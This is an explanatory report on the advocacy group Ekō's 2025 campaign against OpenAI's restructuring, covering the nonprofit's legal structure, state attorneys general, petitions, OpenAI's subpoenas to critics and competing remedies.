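# Ekō's campaign against OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

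## Ekō, OpenAI's nonprofit and the officials who oversee charities

Ekō is an online campaigning group that presses large companies to change their behavior. In 2025 it campaigned to stop OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from removing its business from the control of the charity that founded it. OpenAI had published this plan in December 2024. Because a charity's property must keep serving the charity's purpose, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the plan, and its opponents tried to persuade them. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control in May 2025. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, on terms it had negotiated with the two attorneys general.

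### Ekō

Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman founded the group in 2011 as SumOfUs. It changed its name to Ekō in 2023, three years after Emma Ruby-Sachs, a lawyer and former deputy director of the campaigning network Avaaz, became its executive director. Paid staff run the campaigns, and members can suggest new ones. The group is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" nonprofit, so donors get no tax deduction on small gifts. SumOfUs' *Frequently Asked Questions* says the group chose this form so that it could lobby public officials.

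In a funding proposal for its work on AI, Ekō put its membership at more than 23 million, but that figure is a loose measure of support. Ekō received about 314,000 online donations in 2023, averaging $19.39. Even if each came from a different person, fewer than 2 percent of members gave money that year. The rest presumably sign petitions or write to chief executives. Most of Ekō's income still comes from small gifts. Individuals supplied 77 percent of its $9.06 million income in 2024 and foundations another 22 percent. It takes no money from companies or governments.

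Ekō had some experience with AI companies before it turned to OpenAI, much of it at shareholder meetings. With Open MIC, a shareholder-advocacy group, and two investment firms, it filed proposals at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet asking each company to report on the risk that its generative AI would spread disinformation. The Microsoft proposal won 21.16 percent of the vote in the company's official count of December 2023, not over 30 percent as Ekō says. Ekō may have confused it with a separate proposal at the same meeting, on data operations in "human rights hotspots", which got 33.57 percent.

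OpenAI was privately held, so it had no public shareholder meeting where Ekō could try the same thing. But it had started as a charity, which left it open to pressure from outsiders.

### The charity and the company under it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research laboratory with no products or revenue. Its founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI nonprofit), with the stated goal of advancing AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors gave it $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024). Under its current articles of incorporation, the nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

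By 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than they could hope to raise from donors. Investors had enough money but would want a return, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. The nonprofit therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but the nonprofit's board controlled it. Everyone who took a stake signed an agreement that the company's obligation to OpenAI's Charter, a published statement of its principles, came first, even if this cost them some or all of their money. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

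Under OpenAI's profit cap, each investor agreed in advance to a limit on returns, and any returns above it belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million, so if the stake would otherwise have returned $500 million, the other $400 million went to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

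Most start-ups would never reach a ceiling of 100 times, but OpenAI wrote at the time that if it succeeded it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. If that expectation was realistic, the nonprofit's claim on the excess was potentially its largest asset, and nearly impossible to price.

The directors of the OpenAI nonprofit had a duty to put its charitable purpose first, including in their control of the for-profit, whereas directors of an ordinary company work for the benefit of its shareholders. Not for Private Gain (2025), a group of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others who wrote an open letter against the restructuring, traced this duty to a 1991 Delaware ruling, *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which the court held that those who control a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable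 goals". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the arrangement similarly to a US Senate committee in May 2023, naming humanity, not the investors, as the nonprofit's principal beneficiary.

Six months later the board used its power to fire Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman came back. So the directors did have the authority the documents gave them, but the one time they used it against the chief executive, they could not make the decision last.

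### The original proposal and the money that depended on it

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing this structure. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old for-profit for some of them, at a valuation that independent financial advisers would determine. The PBC would then "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit hired its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

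OpenAI first proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit's activities, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI did not explicitly write that the nonprofit would lose control, as a reporter noted in The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, but the plan is hard to read any other way.

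OpenAI's mission would have remained as the PBC's public purpose. But a PBC's board has to weigh its mission against profit, and the legal form doesn't guarantee that the mission will win, as The News International noted in its report on the plan. Not for Private Gain also argued that the mission would be harder to enforce. An attorney general can hold a charity's directors to their duty, but only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors over how they balance mission and profit, and shareholders have a financial reason to favor profit.

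OpenAI's case for the change was mostly about capital. Large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors on this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its competitors could offer ordinary shares to backers and recruits, while OpenAI could offer only an unfamiliar, capped claim. It also complained that the existing structure barred the board from directly considering the interests of those who financed the mission, and made it difficult for the nonprofit to do much besides control the for-profit. Opponents of the plan saw that control as the nonprofit's purpose. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would end up among the best-resourced in history. In April 2025, a spokesperson similarly told Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, that the nonprofit would grow as the for-profit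 grew.

By then OpenAI had also taken money on the understanding that the change would happen. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and investors could ask for their money back if it had not restructured within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). The money came as convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The notes would convert only if OpenAI became a for-profit and lifted the limits on investors' returns, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI secures $6.6 billion in funding from Microsoft, Nvidia*.

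On 31 March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a much larger round of up to $40 billion. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the first $10 billion was due in April and up to $30 billion more in December. The full second payment depended on OpenAI completing a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 (or, in certain circumstances, early 2026). Otherwise, SoftBank would owe only $10 billion of it. Allowing for the part that SoftBank meant to pass on to other investors, missing the deadline would have cut the whole round from $40 billion to $30 billion, and SoftBank's own share from $30 billion to $20 billion.

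In the terms that SoftBank made public, the condition concerns OpenAI's economic waterfall, the rules for who gets paid what, in which order and up to what limit. It covers the profit cap and similar terms, but not who appoints the board. NBC Philadelphia's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* instead describes it as a requirement that OpenAI turn itself into an "independent" for-profit company. Not for Private Gain found the same gap between financial terms and control in OpenAI's own case. OpenAI had told a court that investors insisted on a simpler capital structure, but it had never explained why this required an end to nonprofit control, which turned out to be unnecessary.

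### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and its beneficiaries are often too many or too scattered to act for themselves. State law therefore has the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, act on their behalf. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit corporations. The OpenAI nonprofit is an extreme case because its beneficiaries, as the Delaware Department of Justice noted, are "all of humanity".

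OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, could enforce the duties that state law places on its directors. OpenAI operates from San Francisco, so Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervised its charitable assets there, meaning property that the law requires a charity to use for its charitable purpose. Under California law, when a nonprofit organises and operates in the state for charitable purposes, all its assets are dedicated exclusively to those purposes. A coalition of California groups relied on that rule in San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025). Bonta's office had dealt with earlier cases of charities turning into businesses, most famously the health insurer Blue Cross of California in the 1990s.

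Goldman wrote that OpenAI needed the approval of both officials. For Delaware, at least, this is slightly simplified, because Jennings eventually issued a statement of no objection, and if she had objected, she would have had to sue to stop OpenAI. Not for Private Gain quoted her as saying afterwards that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Observers disagreed about how much of an obstacle the two officials were. When news of Delaware's interest came out, Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) reported that legal experts thought OpenAI could find a way to proceed, and that Delaware had a reputation for leaving companies and nonprofits alone. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, expected more scrutiny from California, and told The Markup that a spin-off on this scale would not get past Bonta's office without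 careful review.

The investors' deadlines probably gave both officials leverage beyond their formal powers. Neither had to win in court, because a case still running when SoftBank's deadline passed would have put $10 billion at risk. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to reach an agreement with the officials first.

Jennings acted first, opening her review on 9 October 2024 on the basis of press reports. That month she wrote to OpenAI's lawyers asking to see the terms of any deal before it closed. She wrote that the beneficiaries had an interest in seeing that charitable assets did not pass into private hands "without due consideration". Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, responded that under any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive full value for its stake. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*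 (2025) reported that Delaware then publicly disclosed its investigation in a brief to the federal court hearing a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Jennings's office also hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction.

Christopher Lamerdin, a California deputy attorney general, wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024, three weeks before the company published its restructuring plan, as part of what his office called an ongoing investigation. He cited clauses in OpenAI's articles of incorporation under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", and his office's responsibility to protect assets held in charitable trust. He asked what the plan was, how OpenAI meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth. The last question was hard to answer because much of what the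 nonprofit had was control of the business and a claim on profits above the cap, neither of which is traded. Lamerdin wanted a response by 8 January 2025. When The Markup asked whether one had arrived, Bonta's office declined to comment on an open investigation, and OpenAI would not answer questions about the letter on the record.

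## What Ekō did and how OpenAI responded

### The plan Ekō tried to fund

Ekō set out its plans for OpenAI in a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to support. Ekō asked for $100,000 to start an "AI Accountability Hub", which would test several campaigns over about six months and then develop the most promising. The proposal's main example was the campaign against OpenAI's conversion. Staff would have cost $84,000, including an AI safety expert for four months. Another $10,000 would have gone on expenses such as research, polling, advertising and stunts, and $6,000 on technology. Ekō would have accepted as little as $10,000, but it raised nothing on the site.

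The proposal is undated, but Ekō wrote in it that investors were pressing OpenAI to complete its transition within two years. That was a condition of OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, so the proposal is unlikely to be much older than that. It almost certainly predates 5 May 2025, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, because Ekō still hoped to stop the conversion outright. Late 2024 seems most likely, because Ekō called the transition "possible" and did not mention the detailed plan that OpenAI published that December. Ekō also wanted to use the EU's AI Act "when it comes into force", which suggests a date before August 2024, when the Act formally did so. But Ekō probably meant the Act's obligations, most of which applied only later.

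Ekō's main goal was to stop the conversion. If it couldn't, it would seek concessions such as transparency requirements, strong public oversight, and a nonprofit with "practical influence and usable resources". It also expected the campaign to make the public and elites more aware of AI's risks whether or not it won, though almost any well-publicized campaign could do that.

Ekō grouped its possible tactics under three headings:

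- **Corporate and financial:** shareholder resolutions at Microsoft and elsewhere, public pressure on OpenAI's directors about their legal duties, support for dissent among OpenAI's staff, an alliance with institutional investors, and lawsuits to delay the transition.
- **Public:** online activism, stunts for the press, mobilization of AI researchers, partnerships with AI safety groups, and praise for companies with better safety practices.
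- **Legal and regulatory:** a challenge through the California attorney general's office, complaints to the US tax authority about misuse of nonprofit assets, antitrust challenges to Microsoft, complaints under the AI Act, and congressional hearings.

Ekō's known tactics were mostly public. It joined a coalition with a petition, appealed to OpenAI's directors, and bought advertising, some of it aimed at the two attorneys general. There is no public sign that Ekō sued over the conversion or filed any of the tax, antitrust or AI Act complaints. It may have talked to OpenAI employees, but both sides would have had reason to keep that quiet. Ekō helped file a shareholder resolution at Microsoft in 2025, according to *Your impact update* (2025), its year-end message to members. That resolution concerned the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud and AI systems, not OpenAI.

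Ekō had warned on Manifund that it would hold off on further AI campaigns and focus on other work, such as climate, if it couldn't raise enough money to hire the right people. It campaigned against OpenAI anyway, so it presumably found the money elsewhere. It had said it was also approaching individuals outside Manifund, but did not name them.

### The petition and the appeal to Adebayo Ogunlesi

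Ekō's earliest step with a known date was approaching OpenAI in early April 2025, according to NBC News. The petition's start date is less clear. *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move* (Remmelt, 2025) covers appeals made against the plan up to 25 April, starting with one by Public Citizen in September 2024, but does not include Ekō's petition. Ekō may not have launched it yet, or Remmelt may have left out petitions that anyone could sign, since the list consists of letters and legal filings by organizations and experts.

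The campaign had more than 110,000 backers by 12 May, according to Sumaina's report in the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay, *Pressure Mounts on OpenAI Member, Ogunlesi, to Halt Firm’s Profit-driven Transition*. Even if all of them belonged to Ekō, they would be about 0.5 percent of the 23 million members it claims. Sumaina attributed the campaign to a group called the People For AI Coalition, so some backers may not have come through Ekō.

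Little is known about this coalition. Ekō is its only identifiable member, because Sumaina described Emma Ruby-Sachs, Ekō's executive director, as a coalition member. Sumaina also quoted Maen Hammad, a "Tech Accountability Campaigner", without naming his employer. Ekō had wanted allies from outside its usual circles. When a commenter on Manifund suggested that its project could connect people worried about extinction with left-leaning critics of AI companies, Ekō replied that this was exactly its aim and that it was discussing the idea with others in the field. It is not known whether the coalition came out of those discussions.

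The coalition asked Adebayo Ogunlesi, a Nigerian billionaire and investment banker, to block the transition. Ogunlesi had joined OpenAI's board in January 2025 and was its newest member. The campaigners argued that people had welcomed the appointment as a step towards diversity in the governance of technology, and that Ogunlesi should now "rise to the moment". They also said that generative AI had fueled disinformation in Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, and that countries like Nigeria often suffer most from unregulated technology, although the decisions are made in distant boardrooms.

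This gave Nigerian newspapers a local reason to cover an American dispute about corporate form, and at least two did. But their reports are not independent. Leadership's *Nigerian Open AI Board Member Under Pressure As Global Campaign Gains Momentum* (2025) matches much of Sumaina's article word for word, so both evidently worked from the campaign's own statement. Several sentences that Leadership printed as its own reporting appear in ThisDay as quotations from Hammad or Ruby-Sachs. The figure of 110,000 in both articles is therefore the campaign's own count.

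The campaign also exaggerated when it said that Ogunlesi had "the power to stop the transition", since one director among several would have needed to persuade the others. The more realistic hope was probably that a director under personal scrutiny would ask harder questions. OpenAI's directors were legally bound to put the nonprofit's purpose first, so it was reasonable to remind one of them of that duty in public.

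By the time Sumaina's article appeared, OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Ruby-Sachs welcomed this in the article, with reservations, but the campaign was still asking Ogunlesi to stop the transition. Most of the statement was probably written before 5 May and then updated. Neither newspaper reported that anyone had delivered the signatures to OpenAI or to an attorney general.

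The coalition also cited a new California poll, saying "a clear majority" wanted the state's attorney general to block the transition. Neither Sumaina nor Leadership gave the pollster, the sample size, the question or a percentage, so the poll is nearly worthless as evidence. Few Californians are likely to have had a settled view on OpenAI's corporate structure, so their answers would have depended heavily on the question's wording. A question about letting investors take over a charity would presumably get a different answer from one about letting a company raise money as its competitors do.

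### Emails to OpenAI's advisers, and ads for the attorneys general

Ekō's next known target was a panel that OpenAI had created. In April 2025 OpenAI named the members of a nonprofit commission that would advise it on its future philanthropy. They included Dolores Huerta, a labor leader; Monica Lozano, who ran the College Futures Foundation and sat on Apple's board; Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer who had co-chaired the ONE campaign. OpenAI meant the commission partly as a signal that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", according to Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025). The company made a similar point when a coalition of labor groups and nonprofits petitioned Bonta that month. It told Engadget, for *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*, that it wasn't selling the nonprofit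 but "doubling down on its work", and that it looked forward to advice from leaders with experience in community organizations.

Ekō tried to turn these advisers into critics. Its online tool, *Tell the OpenAI Commission*, lets people write to commission members Huerta, Lozano, Oliver or Daniel Zingale, but not to Ross. Ekō must have written the undated page after the announcement of 5 May, because it complained there that Sam Altman had removed the profit cap.

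Ekō gave members talking points to put in their own words instead of a finished letter. The first ones accused OpenAI of undermining nonprofit oversight, silencing internal criticism, breaking promises and becoming less transparent. Ekō then argued that OpenAI had still not explained how the board would get legally enforceable powers to make the company's daily operations serve its mission, and that investors would have even more influence without a profit cap. Another talking point was "Sam Altman can't be trusted."

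Among other requests, Ekō asked the commission to put board oversight ahead of philanthropy in its recommendations. OpenAI had asked the commissioners how a rich charity should spend its money, but Ekō wanted them to say whether that charity could still control the company. The commission could only advise on this, but public criticism from advisers whom OpenAI had chosen for their standing would have been harder to dismiss than criticism from Ekō. It is not known how many emails Ekō's members sent, or whether any recipients answered.

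Ekō's advertising is known mainly from its year-end message to supporters. Ekō ran superhero-themed ads aimed at the attorneys general of California and Delaware, put up flyers outside their offices, and put a large picture of Altman on a billboard in Times Square. It also ran online ads that it said followed OpenAI's directors "wherever they went". The message was written to celebrate the year and includes no dates, costs or audience figures. There's little reason to doubt that the ads ran, but it's unclear whether Jennings, Bonta or the directors noticed them.

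Ekō's choice of targets made sense. Times Square is far from both attorneys general, but a billboard there makes a good photograph for the press and for members. Ekō aimed the flyers and superhero ads at the attorneys general themselves, two elected officials with real leverage over the deal, to suggest that the public would admire an official who stood up to OpenAI. Ekō's argument was political, while other groups supplied the detailed legal case that OpenAI was giving up charitable assets.

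### The subpoena

NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI suspected early on that Elon Musk was involved in Ekō's campaign. Ekō denied that he was. Musk had helped found OpenAI, later started a rival AI company, and was suing to stop the restructuring. In September 2025 OpenAI served Ekō with a subpoena.

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. Parties to an American lawsuit can send one to people and organizations outside the case, and a recipient who thinks it goes too far has to object or ask a court to narrow or cancel it. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI that had received subpoenas, including Ekō; Encode, a three-person group that had worked on California's AI safety law; and The Midas Project, a watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston.

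OpenAI had been looking for links between its critics and Musk for months. In spring 2025 its lawyer asked whether the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which backed a bill that could have blocked the restructuring, had ties to Musk. According to Techreport, the lawyer pointed to similarities between a letter from CANI and Musk's arguments in court. Later OpenAI also found that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, whose owners were an elderly couple. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* described this clue as bordering on the absurd.

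In a 15 May letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) also accused detractors, including Musk, of sponsoring a false narrative about the company. On a page about the dispute, OpenAI has accused Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and coordinating with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. If Musk was secretly paying apparently independent groups to attack OpenAI, the company had an understandable interest in proving it.

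OpenAI used the subpoenas to seek more than donors' names. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff served Calvin at home. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that the company demanded any messages about SB 53, California's AI transparency law, that Calvin had exchanged with state legislators, students or people who used to work at OpenAI. Johnston said that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor The Midas Project had spoken to, and what it had told the former employees.

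Calvin went public on 10 October, and the press soon reported the accusation of intimidation, including in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Calvin believed OpenAI had "used the pretext of their lawsuit against Elon Musk" to frighten its critics. Krietzberg reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the fight with Musk. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, was more combative and accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them". According to The Decoder, O'Leary also said the company wanted to know who had funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes in its competitors.

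Outside lawyers disagreed about the requests. NBC News reported that one litigator thought they were consistent with a sincere search for links to Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see how such funding would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the suspected links were so speculative. Grimmelmann also explained in The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that a subpoena can hurt a small organization even if it has nothing to hide, because it must search its records and prepare detailed answers, which means large legal bills. Fighting the subpoena in court can cost as much.

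Some of the criticism came from current and former OpenAI employees. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas, according to TheZvi's *OpenAI #15*. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put Achiam's career at risk. Achiam agreed that Musk was out to get the company but warned, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, against tactics that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

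OpenAI's defence is strongest on the questions about money. OpenAI could not know who was paying for Ekō's campaign without asking, and Ekō had said it was seeking funds from unnamed individuals. The defence does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages to lawmakers about a transparency law. OpenAI may have both sincerely suspected Musk and wanted to make life harder for its critics, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive mattered.

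A link between Ekō and Musk looks unlikely, though. In the Manifund proposal, written months before the subpoena, Ekō described its progressive activism as a "necessary counterbalance" to approaches such as Musk's litigation. It was also campaigning against Musk's social network, X. In 2025 it gave EU regulators evidence about harmful advertising and extremist campaigns on X and Meta, and it later celebrated a €120 million fine against Musk, which it credited to its pressure. None of this proves where Ekō's money came from, but The Decoder also called the suspected connection between Musk and the subpoenaed groups unsubstantiated.

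It is not publicly known whether Ekō handed over documents in response to the subpoena, negotiated a narrower request or refused to comply. Ekō did not mention the subpoena in its year-end message. Musk's lawsuit had reached trial by May 2026, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

The subpoena did not stop Ekō from criticizing OpenAI. On 21 November 2025, less than a month after the restructuring closed, Ekō published an investigation of Sora 2, OpenAI's video app. *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* (2025) reports that Ekō's researchers opened accounts as teenagers and generated videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm. It also reports that the app recommended antisemitic and racist videos to the accounts within minutes of sign-up. Ekō briefed reporters, including some at Rolling Stone, and sent its findings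 to the attorney general's office.

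## The case put to the attorneys general, and who made it

Ekō's advertising relied on a legal argument that other groups had worked out in much more detail. The argument was that a charity's property stays bound to the charity's purpose. Because OpenAI's business grew inside a charity, neither its value nor control over it may pass to investors unless that purpose is safe. OpenAI's main critics all accepted some version of this argument, but they wanted quite different remedies from the attorneys general, and some of those remedies would have ruled out others.

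### How far the charitable claim reaches

The first step is fairly settled law. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which more than 50 organizations sent to Rob Bonta on 9 April, states it most fully. In California, a charity that accepts property holds it in trust for its declared purposes, as if a donor had set those limits, and cannot use it for a different good cause. The petitioners cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 case in which an appeals court ruled that a corporation that had long run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics instead. The court wrote that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use" and asked only whether that use fitted the corporation's own purposes.

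The second step is historical. The OpenAI nonprofit received almost $50 million in donations and grants in 2018 alone. It used its tax-exempt money to hire leading scientists, who built early systems such as GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2019 it moved most of its staff, research and computing resources into the new for-profit. The petitioners thought this transfer was lawful, but only because the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit. If they were right, ending that control would reopen the question of whether the transfer was lawful.

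The third step is harder, because investors paid for most of what OpenAI built after 2019. Microsoft alone put in about $13 billion, nearly a hundred times the nonprofit's cash donations, so it would be odd to treat the whole company as charitable property because of those donations. But by 2025 the nonprofit owned a claim on profits above the cap and the right to control the company, and both were charitable assets no matter who had funded the company.

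The petition's publicity blurred this distinction. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put those assets at "up to $300 billion", roughly what investors thought the entire company was worth, including their own stakes. That is hard to reconcile with the petition itself, in which the same groups complained that the nonprofit was entitled to only 2 percent of profits until Microsoft reached a cap of about $92 billion.

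Ekō made a much shorter case in its Manifund proposal, warning that the conversion "would effectively privatize billions in charitable assets" and eliminate "crucial public accountability mechanisms". It cited no statute and gave no valuation. Ekō seemed more concerned with who would govern the technology than with who would get the money. It wrote that if OpenAI were the first to build AGI, keeping it under nonprofit governance "could change the course of human history".

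By the time Ekō asked its members to email the nonprofit commission, it had stopped arguing about the charitable assets. Even when it objected to the loss of the profit cap, it did not mention the money the nonprofit would lose. It asked instead for board oversight to be put ahead of philanthropy. This was a sensible change of emphasis, because OpenAI had by then promised that the nonprofit would be both rich and in control, and the promise of control was harder to check.

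### Three remedies that conflict

The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, a California nonprofit, led the April petition. Its other signatories included The California Endowment, the Omidyar Network and several unions, and the coalition later named itself EyesOnOpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step requiring Bonta to respond. A bill in the state legislature, AB 501, would have blocked the conversion, but its sponsor had just rewritten it to deal with aircraft liens, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

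The petitioners asked Bonta to investigate with forensic accounting and then to sue. They wanted a court to halt the restructuring until OpenAI had accounted for everything the nonprofit had received, spent and developed. They said any valuation had to include the nonprofit's right to control the company and come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount Elon Musk and other investors had offered for the nonprofit's assets that February. The assets would then go to charities fully independent of OpenAI.

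Musk's offer was a weak basis for a minimum price, because a rival may bid high to disrupt a competitor and Musk had little reason to expect OpenAI to accept. Still, the bid was useful evidence that control of OpenAI might be worth a great deal of money. OpenAI's December plan had mentioned shares for the nonprofit's economic interest but no payment for control.

The petitioners' model was California in the 1990s, when the state made sure that billions of dollars in charitable assets went to independent foundations as nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies. One of these foundations, The California Wellness Foundation, came out of HealthNet's conversion. Its chief executive, Richard Tate, signed the petition. The precedent shows that a state can make a converting charity pay, and that the money can still fund charitable work decades later.

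It fits OpenAI less well in another respect. A foundation can carry on a health charity's purpose by making grants for health, but it is much less clear how one could ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity without a say over a company building it. *Queen of Angels* adds to the petitioners' difficulty, because under that ruling Bonta could not accept good works in California as a substitute. The petitioners did ask for recipients able to advance OpenAI's charitable purposes, but they named none.

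Not for Private Gain sent its letter to both attorneys general later the same month. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and three Nobel laureates: Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Not for Private Gain argued that the main question was whether giving up control would serve the nonprofit's purpose, and that whether the nonprofit got a fair price was "not the core question". The group said no sum of money could buy back the same influence over AGI. It compared the plan to a charity set up to develop nuclear technology safely selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes.

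It also had support from a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the Hershey charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate company Hershey Foods. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate, since few trusts could ever hold such a position again. The ruling does not bind courts in California or Delaware, but the attorney general won on roughly this argument.

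Not for Private Gain therefore asked the officials to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge. It also wanted the profit cap to stay and AGI to belong to the nonprofit. It wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The group asked for a stronger board, with its own staff, budget and access to information, because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them. It also called for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.

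The obvious objection is that nonprofit control had not achieved much. The group's own letter listed OpenAI's failings under that control, including hurried safety tests and a broken promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team. The group replied in a footnote that when an enforceable commitment is breached, the answer is to enforce it. That is legally reasonable, but it depends on attorneys general willing to sue and directors willing to overrule their chief executive.

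Public Citizen drew the opposite conclusion from much the same record. It first wrote to Bonta in January 2024, asking for an investigation and, if appropriate, the nonprofit's dissolution. It restated the case to both attorneys general, apparently late that year, in *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*. By then it valued the assets at "well north of $30 billion" and wanted them to go to a new charity with no ties to OpenAI.

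Its main reason was that the nonprofit could not bargain honestly with its own subsidiary. Most of the directors who had fired Sam Altman in 2023 were gone. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board, would presumably run the independent company, and might receive shares in it. Worse, investors in the October 2024 round had reportedly been promised an end to nonprofit control. The nonprofit must have agreed to this, so it had given up its strongest bargaining leverage before any talks about price.

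Public Citizen also thought the nonprofit should not hold a large stake in the company. A $30 billion stake in a company worth $150 billion would be 20 percent, probably enough to make the nonprofit the largest shareholder. Public Citizen did not trust this nonprofit to use such power for its mission, and expected investors to demand limits on its voting rights anyway. It repeated the objection when OpenAI announced a much bigger stake. In Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Should Not Be Allowed to Receive $100B Stake*, Robert Weissman said the nonprofit would effectively become a corporate foundation that served the company's interests. If the attorneys general would not dissolve it, he wanted them to at least send the money to independent charities.

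Bonta and Jennings could not have satisfied all three groups. If the nonprofit kept control, as Not for Private Gain wanted, there would be no sale and no proceeds to distribute. If its assets went to independent charities, the board that Not for Private Gain hoped to strengthen would have little left to govern. The petitioners and Public Citizen were closer to each other, since both thought OpenAI's leaders and investors had captured the nonprofit. But Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, told KQED that his coalition did not oppose conversions as such. It wanted a proper accounting and an independent charity at the end.

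The petition does not make clear what would happen to control of OpenAI. The petitioners listed the right to control OpenAI among the assets to be valued, and they wanted all the assets transferred. Read literally, this could put an independent charity in charge of OpenAI. However, the foundation's press release asked only for a transfer of the assets' "assessed value", which suggests the coalition mostly wanted money.

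Ekō's position was closest to that of Not for Private Gain. Both wanted to stop the conversion, and even Ekō's fallback demands assumed that the nonprofit would survive with some influence. Ekō's later call for legally enforceable oversight also matches Not for Private Gain's central demand. The main difference is that Ekō was prepared to settle for less, while Not for Private Gain offered the attorneys general no fallback in its letter.

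### OpenAI's reply to the petition

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petitioners on 15 May, ten days after the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they argued mainly that the petition rested on "factual misconceptions". They wrote that the nonprofit was not converting into anything, and that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control.

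This was correct by 15 May, at least on paper, but not on 9 April, when the December plan still stood. The lawyers themselves wrote that the board had decided "this month" to keep the nonprofit in control. The petitioners had understood the plan well enough, but OpenAI had since changed it after talks with both attorneys general, whom the petitioners and others had been lobbying.

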